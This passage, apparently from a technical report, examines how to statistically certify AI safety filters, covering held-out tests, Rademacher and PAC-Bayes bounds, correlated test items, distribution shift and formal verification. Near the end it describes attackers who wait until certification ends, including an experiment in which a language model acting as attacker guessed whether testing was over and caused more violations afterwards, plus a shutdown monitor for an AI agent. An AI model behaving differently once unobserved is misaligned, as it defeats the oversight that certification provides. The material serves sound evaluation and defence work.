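| Only that it failed | 528 |
| Whether it beat the best earlier attempt | 919 |
| The exact number of misses | about 8,400 |
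| The missed outputs themselves, with a fresh test set each time | 528 per attempt, up to 5,280 |

Fresh test sets also need the correction for ten attempts. If the team used 299 new items each time, a filter with a miss rate just above 1% would have a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. Fresh items cost more, but they let the developers read every missed output and add the old test sets to the training data.

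Once developers have read the test items, a team can reuse them only if it restricted the possible patches in advance. For instance, it could commit to combinations of at most ten rules from a fixed library of 1,000. The earlier figure of about 5,700 harmful outputs then holds however the team chose its combination.

Developers who are told only that a filter failed a pass-or-fail test don't know what to fix, so they need a separate development set that they can inspect freely. A good filter is also more likely to fail a longer test. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, it has a 74% chance of catching all the outputs in a test of 299, but only a 59% chance in a test of 528. Allowing a few misses on a larger test also helps with this problem.

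The evaluator must also set a limit on false alarms, since a filter that blocks everything would pass any test for misses. If the evaluator splits the allowed failure probability equally between the two tests and announces only whether the filter passed both, ten attempts require 597 harmful outputs. If the evaluator also reveals which test the filter failed, the number rises to 1,392.

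## Certifying a filter on the data that trained it

When labelled harmful outputs are scarce, a team may want to train its filter on all of them and leave none for testing. The filter's error rate on those outputs will then be lower, on average, than its error rate on new ones, because training selected the filter for doing well on them. The Rademacher theorem covers this case because it holds for whichever member of a fixed class the training algorithm picks. It is hard to find a class rich enough to contain a good filter but simple enough to give a useful bound.

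### Large networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers after replacing the labels with random ones. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 9.8% on new images, about the same as guessing among the ten categories. With the correct labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but up to 89.3% on new ones. On ImageNet, a larger version fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

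This experiment comes close to measuring empirical Rademacher complexity directly. A class that can fit any random labels has the maximum complexity of 0.5, so the bound exceeds 100%. (Zhang and colleagues give the value as about 1 because they code decisions as +1 and −1.)

Collecting more data helps only when the sample is so large that the network can no longer fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2m + d parameters can produce every possible labelling of m items with d features. For 10,000 items with 4,096 features, that is about 24,000 parameters, while current filters have hundreds of millions or billions.

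The complexity also doesn't depend on the true labels. It is the same for the network that errs on 11% of new images and the one that errs on 90%, so the bound can't distinguish them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the class can't be simple, even in effect. If it were, training error would be close to true error, so the high true error that random labels force would have shown up during training.

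### Attempts to shrink the class

A training algorithm never reaches most of the networks in its class, so researchers tried to bound the complexity of a smaller class, such as networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of almost 5. The networks' weights moved further from their starting values as the training set grew, which more than cancelled the benefit of the extra data. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

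Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed cases in which no choice of a smaller class can help. The simplest case uses a linear classifier with a few useful features and far more noise features than training items. Training adds up the items, each multiplied by its label, so the weights contain a copy of every item's noise. Below, a positive score means a correct decision.

| Item | Score from useful features | Score from noise | Total |
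|---|---|---|---|
| Training item | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New item | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training item with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier labels almost all new items correctly. But reversing the noise in every training item gives a dataset that was just as likely to be drawn, and the classifier mislabels every item in it. Consider a bound that limits the gap between true and observed error, in either direction, for every classifier that training might produce. It must account for this dataset, so it has to allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

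A certificate needs only an upper bound on the true error, since nobody is harmed if the true error is lower than observed. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged that their result wouldn't apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they knew of no easy way to make the existing methods one-sided. Their proof also covers only particular examples, although later papers sometimes describe it as covering all of deep learning.

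*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) analyses a simpler surrogate that behaves much like the trained classifier. It bounds the surrogate's error over its class and adds the differences between the two classifiers' error rates. This explains good performance in examples where the data distribution is known. A team that wants a certificate doesn't know the distribution, so it can't calculate how much the two true error rates differ.

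Other researchers bound the error only over the networks that training passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, explain that such bounds must also include a term for how strongly this set of networks depends on the data, and that this term is intractable for practical training methods. The newest versions instead assume that training is stable, meaning that changing a few training items changes the result only slightly. An evaluator would have to justify that assumption for the filter being certified.

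For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) reports Rademacher bounds below 100% even with far more parameters than data. This advances the theory, but a bound well below 100% can still be too loose to certify a 1% miss rate.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for networks with so many parameters, no bound computed from only the training set and the trained classifier can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and distribution. A held-out set avoids this limit because it adds information the training set lacks.

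### A linear probe with bounded weights

The Rademacher bound works better for a linear probe. Like Cunningham and colleagues' best probe, this probe reads a language model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the output if the total is positive.

Limiting the size of the weights isn't enough by itself, because halving every weight leaves all the decisions unchanged. The bound therefore also uses the margin, which is the probe's score on an item, counted as positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. Let B be the greatest length of an activation vector, W the greatest allowed length of the weight vector, and γ a required margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every probe within the limit satisfies

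true error rate ≤ share of training items with a margin below γ + 2BW/(γ√m) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The middle term is calculated as follows. For any sequence of random signs, the weight vector that best fits them points in the direction of the signed sum of the activation vectors. This sum is a random walk of m steps, each no longer than B, so the average length of the sum is at most B√m. The complexity of the scores is therefore at most BW/√m. To get from scores to errors, the proof uses a loss that falls linearly from 1 at a margin of 0 to 0 at a margin of γ. This loss changes by at most 1/γ per unit of score, so its complexity is at most BW/(γ√m). The bound holds for every possible sample, so it also applies to the population complexity, and the sampling term doesn't need the factor of 3.

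Suppose BW/γ is 10 and the team has 100,000 training items. The middle term is 6.3 percentage points and the sampling term is 0.4, so the total slack is 6.7 points. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. For a probe on 4,096 activations, the VC term given earlier would be 59 points on the same data.

Even so, reducing the slack to one point takes about 4.5 million training items. If the claim is about misses, m counts only the harmful training items. With the roughly 3,300 harmful responses in SafeRLHF, the largest of the six public test sets discussed earlier, the slack would be 37 points.

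Before it sees the data, the team has to fix the layer that the probe reads, the margin γ and the limit W on the weights. Doubling the weights also doubles the margins, so only the ratio W/γ matters. The limit B on the length of activation vectors must also hold in deployment, which the team can ensure by shortening any longer vector to length B. To choose among 32 layers and ten margins after seeing the data, the team can use a union bound over the 320 combinations, which raises the slack only from 6.7 to 7.0 points.

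A ratio of 10 is not guaranteed, however. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to √m while the margin stays the same. With the scores above, the middle term therefore stays at about 190% at any sample size. The example requires many more features than training items, so it mainly concerns teams that train a probe with thousands of features on a few hundred outputs. An explicit limit on the weights prevents this growth, but more training items may then fall short of the margin.

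### Paying for a description instead of a class

A different kind of bound depends on the classifier that training found and not on everything it could have found. The team first fixes a code that can describe any classifier in the class as a string of bits. It then gives a classifier with a description of b bits a share 2⁻ᵇ of the allowed failure probability. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1, so a union bound covers the whole class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the resulting bound, which for 0-1 loss is

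true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √( (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

A class that can fit random labels is no longer a problem in itself. Random labels have no pattern, so a classifier that reproduces m of them generally needs a description of about m bits. With no training errors and one bit per item, an exact version of the bound limits the error rate to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. A classifier that fits real labels by finding a pattern may have a much shorter description, and therefore a much lower bound. Wilson argues that this explains how large networks can generalise, and that Rademacher complexity can't explain it.

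This is a special case of PAC-Bayes bounds, which also cover classifiers drawn at random from a distribution chosen after training. The bound is looser the further that distribution is from one fixed beforehand, called the prior. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) points out that any compression scheme implies a prior, in which models with shorter codes are more probable. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) found that networks trained on structured data can be compressed much further than researchers had known.

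Describing a whole language model still takes far too many bits. A filter with 0.8 billion parameters, stored at two bits each, would have to classify about 110 billion training items without an error to certify an error rate of 1%. The method becomes practical when the team starts from an existing filter and counts only the bits needed to describe its changes.

### Certificates for adapted safety filters

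In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certified five published filters: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They froze each filter and trained a small adaptor, a set of numbers that modifies the filter's weights, on the same items they used for certification. They then rounded these numbers to a few bits, compressed them and used their compressed length in a PAC-Bayes bound.

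The most common adaptor, LoRA, adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix and still contains a lot of information. Lamb and colleagues' version, LoRA-GT, can use as few as one trained number per layer. The larger Llama Guard has 32 layers, so these numbers take 64 bits at two bits each. An earlier method also stored a 16-bit scale for every layer, for a total of 576 bits. LoRA-GT shares one scale among all layers, so its total is 80 bits.

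The experiments used four datasets. Egida contains attempts to provoke harmful answers from ten open models, OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts, and Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails contain prompts with responses. The table shows results for the smaller Llama Guard, using the LoRA-GT adaptor with the lowest certificate on each dataset. The last column gives the Clopper-Pearson bound computed from the errors on the separate test items.

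| Dataset | Training items | Certificate from training items | Error rate on test items | Test items | Bound from test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 39.4% | 20.4% | 196 | 26% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 29.7% | 16.4% | 336 | 20% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 31.6% | 28.7% | 1,925 | 30% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 22.6% | 21.3% | 33,396 | 22% |

These certificates are far better than any the Rademacher theorem gives for a network of this size. On BeaverTails, the certificate is only 1.3 percentage points above the test error. LoRA-GT gave the lowest bound in every comparison across all five filters, and adaptor length mattered more than filter size. The certificates are much looser on the small datasets, and on Egida, 196 fresh items give a bound 13 points lower than 792 training items do.

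The certificates for ordinary LoRA adaptors were vacuous in every case. On BeaverTails, the adaptors' descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or at least 2.6 bits for each training item. A harmful-or-harmless label takes one bit, so such an adaptor has room to store every label it was trained on.

The short adaptors are also less accurate. Lamb and colleagues describe the drop as generally small, and on BeaverTails it is between 2.1 and 6.7 points. For the smaller Llama Guard, though, the error rate rises from about 11% with LoRA to 20% on Egida, and from about 12% to 28% on Aegis. The PAC-Bayes bound can't certify the more accurate LoRA filters, but a held-out test can. After a union bound over the six LoRA settings they tried, the test certifies error rates of at most about 18% on Egida and 15% on BeaverTails, both well below the certificates for LoRA-GT.

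The certificates apply only while the monitored model and its prompts stay the same, and only if the frozen filter is independent of the items used for certification. Lamb and colleagues write that they know of no filter originally trained on the certification datasets, but they couldn't rule this out for filters that other developers had trained.

### What it costs to hold nothing out

The filters in this study make too many errors to be certified at a 1% error rate, so this calculation assumes a perfect one. The 80-bit description must also encode its own length to be self-contained, which brings it to 91 bits. By Lamb and colleagues' formula, an adaptor with no training errors then needs about 7,050 items to certify an error rate of 1% at 95% confidence. A direct union bound with exact binomial probabilities needs 6,575 items, and a held-out test needs 299.

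A team with 7,050 items could therefore hold out 299 of them, about 4%, and train on the rest. It would get the same certificate and could use an adaptor of any length. The share is similar for smaller datasets. With 792 items and no errors, the 80-bit adaptor gets a bound of 8.4%, and a held-out set of 34 items gives the same bound.

When filters make errors, the held-out share has to be larger. Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and compared the resulting bounds with their PAC-Bayes certificates. The held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates at about 10% of the data on Egida (79 items) and OpenAI Moderation (134 items), and at about 1% on Aegis (290 items). On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within three points of each other. The certificate was better by as much as 27 points on Egida, but only when the held-out set was very small (1% of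 Egida is eight items).

Lamb and colleagues reply that held-out bounds do not explain why a filter generalises. Such a bound depends only on the number of items and the errors on them, so an adaptor of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same guarantee if they make the same errors. The point is fair, and a theory of which adaptations generalise could help developers decide what to train. But the missing explanation is not a defect in a certificate, because two filters with the same error rate expose users to errors equally, however long their descriptions are.

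An explanation should also help people pick better filters, but the evidence that the certificate does this is weak. Lamb and colleagues compared choosing an adaptor by its certificate with choosing it by its error rate on a held-out 10% of the data. For the smaller Llama Guard, the average test error over the four datasets was 21.7% when they chose by certificate and 20.9% when they chose by held-out error, even though holding out data left less for training. On Egida, choosing by certificate gave a shorter adaptor with a test error of 20.4%, while choosing by held-out error gave a longer one with 16.8%.

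Description-length bounds have one practical advantage over a held-out test: the team can read the filter's mistakes, retrain it and recompute the certificate on the same items as often as it likes, because the bounds hold for every adaptor in the code at once. The team must fix the frozen filter, the form of the adaptor and the code in advance, and any other choice it bases on the items adds to the description length. Recording which of 1,000 settings it chose adds only ten bits, but rewriting the filter's prompt in response to its mistakes can add many more. If the new prompt compresses to 1,000 bits, certifying an error rate of 1% takes about 71,000 items without an error.

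## Whether test items are independent draws from deployment

The sample sizes so far all depend on the assumption that the team draws its test items independently from the traffic the filter will face. Real test sets often break this assumption. Items written from one template tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. Deployment may contain outputs unlike any in the test. Attackers also search for whatever the filter misses, so no fixed distribution describes what they will send. A team can make up for overlapping items by collecting more items, but a larger test does not help against a change in traffic or an attacker who adapts.

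### Templates and effective sample size

Safety suites often contain many variants of a few ideas. Developers fill one template with different topics, paraphrase or translate a request, or count every turn of a conversation as an item. If a filter misses one variant, it is more likely to miss the others. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the losses are within a group of related items, called a cluster. It is the share of the losses' variance that comes from differences between clusters, so it is 0 if the items in a cluster fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

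With b items in each cluster, the variance of the observed error rate is 1 + (b − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. This factor is called the design effect, and the effective sample size is the number of items divided by it. Suppose a team fills each of 300 templates in ten ways to get 3,000 harmful outputs, and the correlation ρ within a template is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 items are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. If the filter misses none, the team can certify a miss rate of about 0.55%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent items.

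Adding more variants of the same templates would help little, because even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample size only to 600. To certify 0.1% with ten items per template, the team would need about 16,500 items from 1,650 templates, but with one item per template, 2,995 items would be enough.

Kaur notes that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, where each template has its own miss rate drawn from a beta distribution. If the average miss rate is μ and the correlation is 0.5, the filter catches all ten items of a template with probability (1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3)…(1 − μ/10). For 300 clean templates at 95% confidence, this gives a bound of 0.34%, so the simpler method was too cautious here.

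The beta distribution is an assumption. In the worst case with the same correlation, the filter never misses items from most templates and misses about half the items from the rest, which gives a bound of 0.50%. If all variants of a template behave identically, the effective sample size is 300, the number of templates.

| Assumption about items from one template | Equivalent independent items | Bound from a clean test of 3,000 |
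|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Correlation 0.5, beta-binomial | 879 | 0.34% |
| Correlation 0.5, least favourable case | 600 | 0.50% |
| Correlation 0.5, design effect | 545 | 0.55% |
| Identical, or correlation unknown | 300 | 0.99% |

The last row is valid for any correlation, because a filter can't be more likely to catch all ten items from a template than to catch one of them. A team will often have to use this row, because the losses don't vary in a test without misses and so provide no information about the correlation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) suggests estimating the variance between sources from earlier results. A team could use results from an older filter that made more mistakes, but it would have to assume that the new filter's misses cluster in the same way.

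Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, uses about 45 questions generated from each of its rules. Across 30 language models, the correlation within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. Correcting for this widened a typical confidence interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

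Running a model repeatedly on the same item adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore bound the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate users encounter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that developers report the correlation or the effective sample size,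 but none of the nine disclosures that Kaur reviewed did so. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting conservatively, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as a single unit.

### Error bars for grouped items

When a test does produce errors, the team can estimate the effect of grouping from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for survey data. For each cluster, the team adds up the differences between the items' losses and the overall error rate, then squares the sum. It adds these squares across clusters, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. If the items in a cluster fail together, their differences have the same sign and the squared sum is large.

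In Miller's results for Anthropic models, clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. The required number of items grows with the square of this ratio, so matching the precision of independent questions would take about nine times as many DROP questions and about three and a half times as many MGSM questions.

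For a good filter, though, this method gives bounds that are too low. If the filter misses no items, the clustered standard error is 0, and so is the upper bound on the miss rate. Suppose instead that it misses only the ten items from one of the 300 templates. The observed miss rate is 0.33%, with an ordinary standard error of 0.11 points and a clustered one of 0.33 points. The clustered error gives an approximate upper bound of 0.88%. But the data are effectively one failure in 300 trials, for which the Clopper-Pearson bound is 1.6%.

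Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that, with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also perform poorly.

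*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested several corrections on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people. The classifier was right on 90% of texts on average, and the correlation within a person was about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true rate 93.0% of the time. A further correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. With fewer than 20 people, intervals from resampling whole people contained the true rate less than 90% of the time. These simulations don't show how the corrections perform at error rates near 0.1%.

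If the templates are independent, the team can get an exact bound by counting a template as failed when the filter misses any of its items, then computing the Clopper-Pearson bound with the number of templates as the sample size. The share of templates with at least one miss can't be lower than the average miss rate, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on the miss rate. It will be too high for the miss rate if many templates have only an occasional miss.

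### Rademacher bounds for dependent data

The Rademacher theorem can handle groups in a similar way if the team treats each template as one item whose loss is the average over its variants. The templates are independent and their losses lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies with m = 300. Its sampling term rises from 7.4 percentage points with 3,000 items to 23.5 with 300.

The team also needs to draw one random sign per template. If it draws a separate sign for each of ten identical variants, the signs largely cancel and the measured complexity is about three times too small. For a free threshold on this suite, it would be about 0.014 instead of the correct 0.044.

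Outputs in a traffic log have no clear groups, but each may depend on those just before it. Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended Rademacher bounds to such data in 2008. They assume that the process is stationary, meaning its distribution doesn't change over time, and that dependence fades as the gap between outputs grows. The coefficient β(*a*) measures the dependence that remains between past and future outputs when the gap between them is *a* items. It is the total-variation distance between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if past and future were independent, which is the largest difference in the probabilities the two distributions give to any event.

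As *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) explains, the proof thins the sample until the remaining items are almost independent. It divides m items into 2μ blocks of a items each, so that m = 2μa, and in effect only μ items count. For a single filter the slack is

√( ln(2/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1) · β(a).

If the team has 3,000 consecutive outputs and dependence fades within ten items, μ is 150 and the slack is at least 11.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing the slack to one point takes about 369,000 outputs, even if β(10) is 0.

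The theorem also requires β(10) to be below 0.00017 in this example, since otherwise δ′ would not be positive. The team can't confirm this from its sample. If a long output had a one-in-5,000 chance of repeating the one ten places earlier, β(10) would already be too high, but 3,000 outputs would probably contain no such repeat. Estimators for mixing coefficients exist, but showing that β(10) is this small would take far more data than the test itself. *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* (2012) says that the Rademacher bounds can often be computed from data. The complexity can be, but *Mixture of Online and Offline Experts for Non-stationary Time Series* (2022) notes that the mixing assumption is hard to verify in practice.

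*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) gives a bound in which the time that dependence takes to fade adds to the required sample size instead of multiplying it, so dependence increases the sample size less. But the bound requires a very small training error on all but a few items, data that are essentially low-dimensional, and a stricter form of mixing.

Sequential Rademacher complexity needs no mixing assumption. Its definition lets each item depend on the random signs drawn so far and takes the largest value over all such sequences. For a single filter, the complexity is still 0. For a free threshold on scores that can take any value, it is 0.5, the maximum. After each sign, the next score can fall where the thresholds that fit the signs so far still disagree, so some threshold always fits the whole sequence of signs. The same class has an ordinary complexity of 0.0144 on 3,000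 independent items.

For a filter fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality also holds for dependent items if the true error rate is replaced by the average of the error rates at each step, given everything that came before. The 14,979 items for one percentage point of slack are therefore enough even without independence. But the certificate covers only the period in which the team collected the items. Extending it to the following month requires an assumption about how much the traffic will change.

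### When deployment differs from the test

Traffic can change because the developer updates the monitored model or its system prompt, because new users arrive, or because people start using another language. An error rate is the probability of an event, so by the definition of total-variation distance,

error rate in deployment ≤ error rate on the test distribution + total-variation distance.

If the distance is 0.02, a certified miss rate of 0.1% becomes a limit of 2.1% in deployment. The actual rate could come close to that limit if 2% of harmful outputs were in a language that the test didn't include and the filter missed all of them. More test items can reduce the 0.1% but not the 2%. To certify a 1% miss rate in deployment, the team would need to show that the distance is below 0.01, however many items it tests.

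For a claim about how often the classifier misses harmful outputs, the relevant distance is between the harmful outputs in the test and those in deployment. Harmful outputs are rare, so they can change completely while the traffic as a whole barely changes.

The effect is milder if only the mix of known categories changes. If no category is more than three times as common in deployment as in the test, and the filter's miss rate within each category stays the same, the deployment miss rate is at most three times the test miss rate. A certified bound of 0.1% then becomes 0.3%, and more test items do lower this bound. The team can also certify each category separately. With five categories and a failure probability of 1% for each, the filter must catch all of 459 harmful test outputs per category, or 2,295 in total, to certify a 1% miss rate for any mix of the five.

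Rodemann and Bailie's *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (2025) gives bounds for algorithms that choose or label some of their own training data. The bounds add a term for how far the algorithm has moved the sample from the original one, which can be calculated from the algorithm's rules. The initial sample must still be i.i.d., and the bounds don't cover cases in which the target distribution itself changes, as it does when users change.

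Kaur compared two public suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the suites scored about 0.18 for text similarity with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. A clean result on such a suite sets no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the evaluator can justify an assumption that links the suite to deployment. Kaur adds that the queries represent ordinary use, so the suites could still resemble requests from people trying to cause harm.

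*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) measured how much the accuracy of filters fell on unseen prompts, using about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones.

| Filter | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
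| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Part of these drops comes from the different mix of prompts in the two sets. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. Llama Guard 3 passed 97% of harmless prompts, which raised its accuracy on the public set. The study's totals imply that it blocked only about a fifth of harmful prompts in either set, so its 26-point drop is little evidence that it handles new prompts worse. The same calculation suggests that IBM's Granite Guardian blocked about half the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did do much worse on the new set, where it blocked roughly a third of harmful prompts, compared with about 91% in the public set.

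Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, so they are not a sample of deployment traffic. The margin of error on them is about 8 points. The study can't show whether Qwen3Guard did worse because the new prompts were of a different kind or because its training data included the public ones. The study tested filters on prompts, and their accuracy on outputs might fall by a different amount.

Differences between subjects can be just as large. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on examples generated from more than 150 published safety policies. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of violations in cybersecurity but only 3.4% of those based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. If a tenth of its harmful traffic shifted from cybersecurity to GDPR violations, its miss rate would rise by about 7 percentage points. Some of this gap reflects disagreement about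 what counts as harmful, since a filter may never have learned to enforce data protection rules.

### Attackers who respond to the filter

Attackers change the traffic on purpose. An attacker who finds a kind of input the filter misses can send it repeatedly, so a miss rate of 0.1% on last month's traffic does not limit how often attacks succeed.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analysed how much harm such an attacker can do after certification. The attacker leaves the system alone during testing, so the evaluator sees exactly what it would see without an attack. Once the evaluator issues a certificate that it can't withdraw, the attacker intervenes. Suppose the evaluator certifies an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, and the system then handles H cases without inspection. If the attacker can raise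 the rate of harmful events from p to v, the expected number of additional events is at least

H · (v − p) · (1 − γ).

This formula does not include the number of test items. Suppose a filter with a 0.1% miss rate passes its test 95% of the time and then handles 10,000 harmful outputs. If attackers raise the miss rate to 50%, they cause about 4,740 additional misses on average, whether the team tested 299 items or 299,000.

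Singh considers several changes to the test. A stricter test supports a stronger claim about the system during testing, but it needs many more trials and leaves the formula unchanged. In one robot simulation with a normal event rate of 45%, ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,900 trials on average, while the experiment had 40. Postponing the certificate doesn't help either if the same uninspected period follows.

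Keeping the certificate secret may not be enough. In one experiment, a language model played the attacker with only unreliable hints about whether testing had ended. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that it was past certification during testing and a 74% chance afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random, although the difference is no longer clear if undefined outcomes are counted against it.

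It does help to keep observing the system and to be able to stop it. Singh's monitor compares the number of harmful events so far with a reference rate and permanently shuts the system down if the evidence of a higher rate becomes strong enough. In tests with an AI banking agent, the monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current value. Part of the reduction came from stopping the agent, which completed only about half of its tasks. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

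The experiments involved agents and simulated robots. A filter is harder to monitor this way because someone has to label deployed outputs to find the misses. The monitor also can't undo misses that happened before the alarm. The mathematical guarantee is weak for rare events too. With a reference rate of 0.1% and 10,000 harmful outputs, it allows up to about 1,145 misses more than the ten expected, although the monitor may well stop the system sooner.

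A team can test against adaptive attackers by hiring people to play that role. Each independent campaign counts as one trial, so it takes 299 failed campaigns to certify that at most 1% of similar campaigns succeed. Kaur points out that even a few campaigns can be informative if they would usually succeed against a bad system and usually fail against a good one. If the success rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is good by nine. To estimate the success rate against a bad system, the team has to run the same campaign against a system with a known weakness. The result applies only to attackers about as skilled as the ones hired.

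### Worst-case losses and formal verification

Adversarial Rademacher complexity uses a loss that accounts for some of the attacker's choices. For each item, the evaluator defines a set of changes an attacker could make, such as replacing up to five words. The worst-case loss is 1 if the filter errs on any permitted version of the item and 0 otherwise. The Rademacher complexity of these worst-case losses gives a bound on how often attackers can find a successful change.

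For a fixed filter, this complexity is again 0. If no permitted change gets any of 299 harmful outputs past the filter, the team can certify a worst-case miss rate of 1%. But checking every permitted change is difficult. Replacing any five words in a 100-word text, with ten synonyms available for each, gives about 7.5 trillion versions. An attacker might find a miss that the evaluator's search did not, so an incomplete search certifies the filter only against that search. The original items must still be i.i.d. draws from deployment, but attackers can start from other texts or make changes outside the permitted set.

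The worst-case loss is easy to calculate for a linear probe, but the resulting bound can be much weaker. In the earlier example of a probe on 4,096 activations, the complexity term rises from 6.3 percentage points to as much as 10.4 if an attacker can shift every activation by 1% of the length of the longest activation vector. The margin required on each item also grows by a factor of up to 7.4, so many more items may count as errors.

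Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) verify the last layer of a filter. This layer multiplies each number in the model's final internal representation by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. They collect the representations of known harmful texts and draw a box around them. The sum is lowest at the corner of the box where each coordinate with a positive weight has its smallest value and each coordinate with a negative weight has its largest. If the score at this corner is above the blocking threshold, the filter blocks every point in the box. Checking this takes one pass through the coordinates, although the box contains infinitely many points.

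They trained three filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and built the boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. Every box contained points that the filter would let through. Some of these failures were real, since several of the original texts scored 0.07 or lower, far below the thresholds. The Llama filter had caught all 100 harmful texts in a separate test, but a perfect result on so few texts does not rule out such failures.

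Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful representations and calculated how much of each distribution's probability lies above the threshold. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but the filter then also blocked 59 of 100 harmless texts.

These percentages describe the fitted distributions, which may differ from real texts. If the Llama filter caught only 80% of such texts, its chance of catching all 100 in the test would have been about one in five billion. The boxes don't match real texts exactly either. A single box for Llama contained only 23% of new harmful examples, and a point inside a box may not correspond to any possible text. The proof also leaves out the rest of the model, which turns a text into its representation, and it covers only the kinds of harm in the 10,000 texts.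 It can reveal weaknesses in a filter, but it does not bound the miss rate in deployment.

### Checks an evaluator can run

If the team picks outputs at random from a complete log of traffic, those outputs are independent draws from the log, even if neighbouring outputs in it are related. *GYROval* makes the general point that whether a sample needs a clustering correction depends on how it was drawn, not only on whether its items are correlated. The log must include the outputs that the filter blocked, and the certificate covers only the period of the log.

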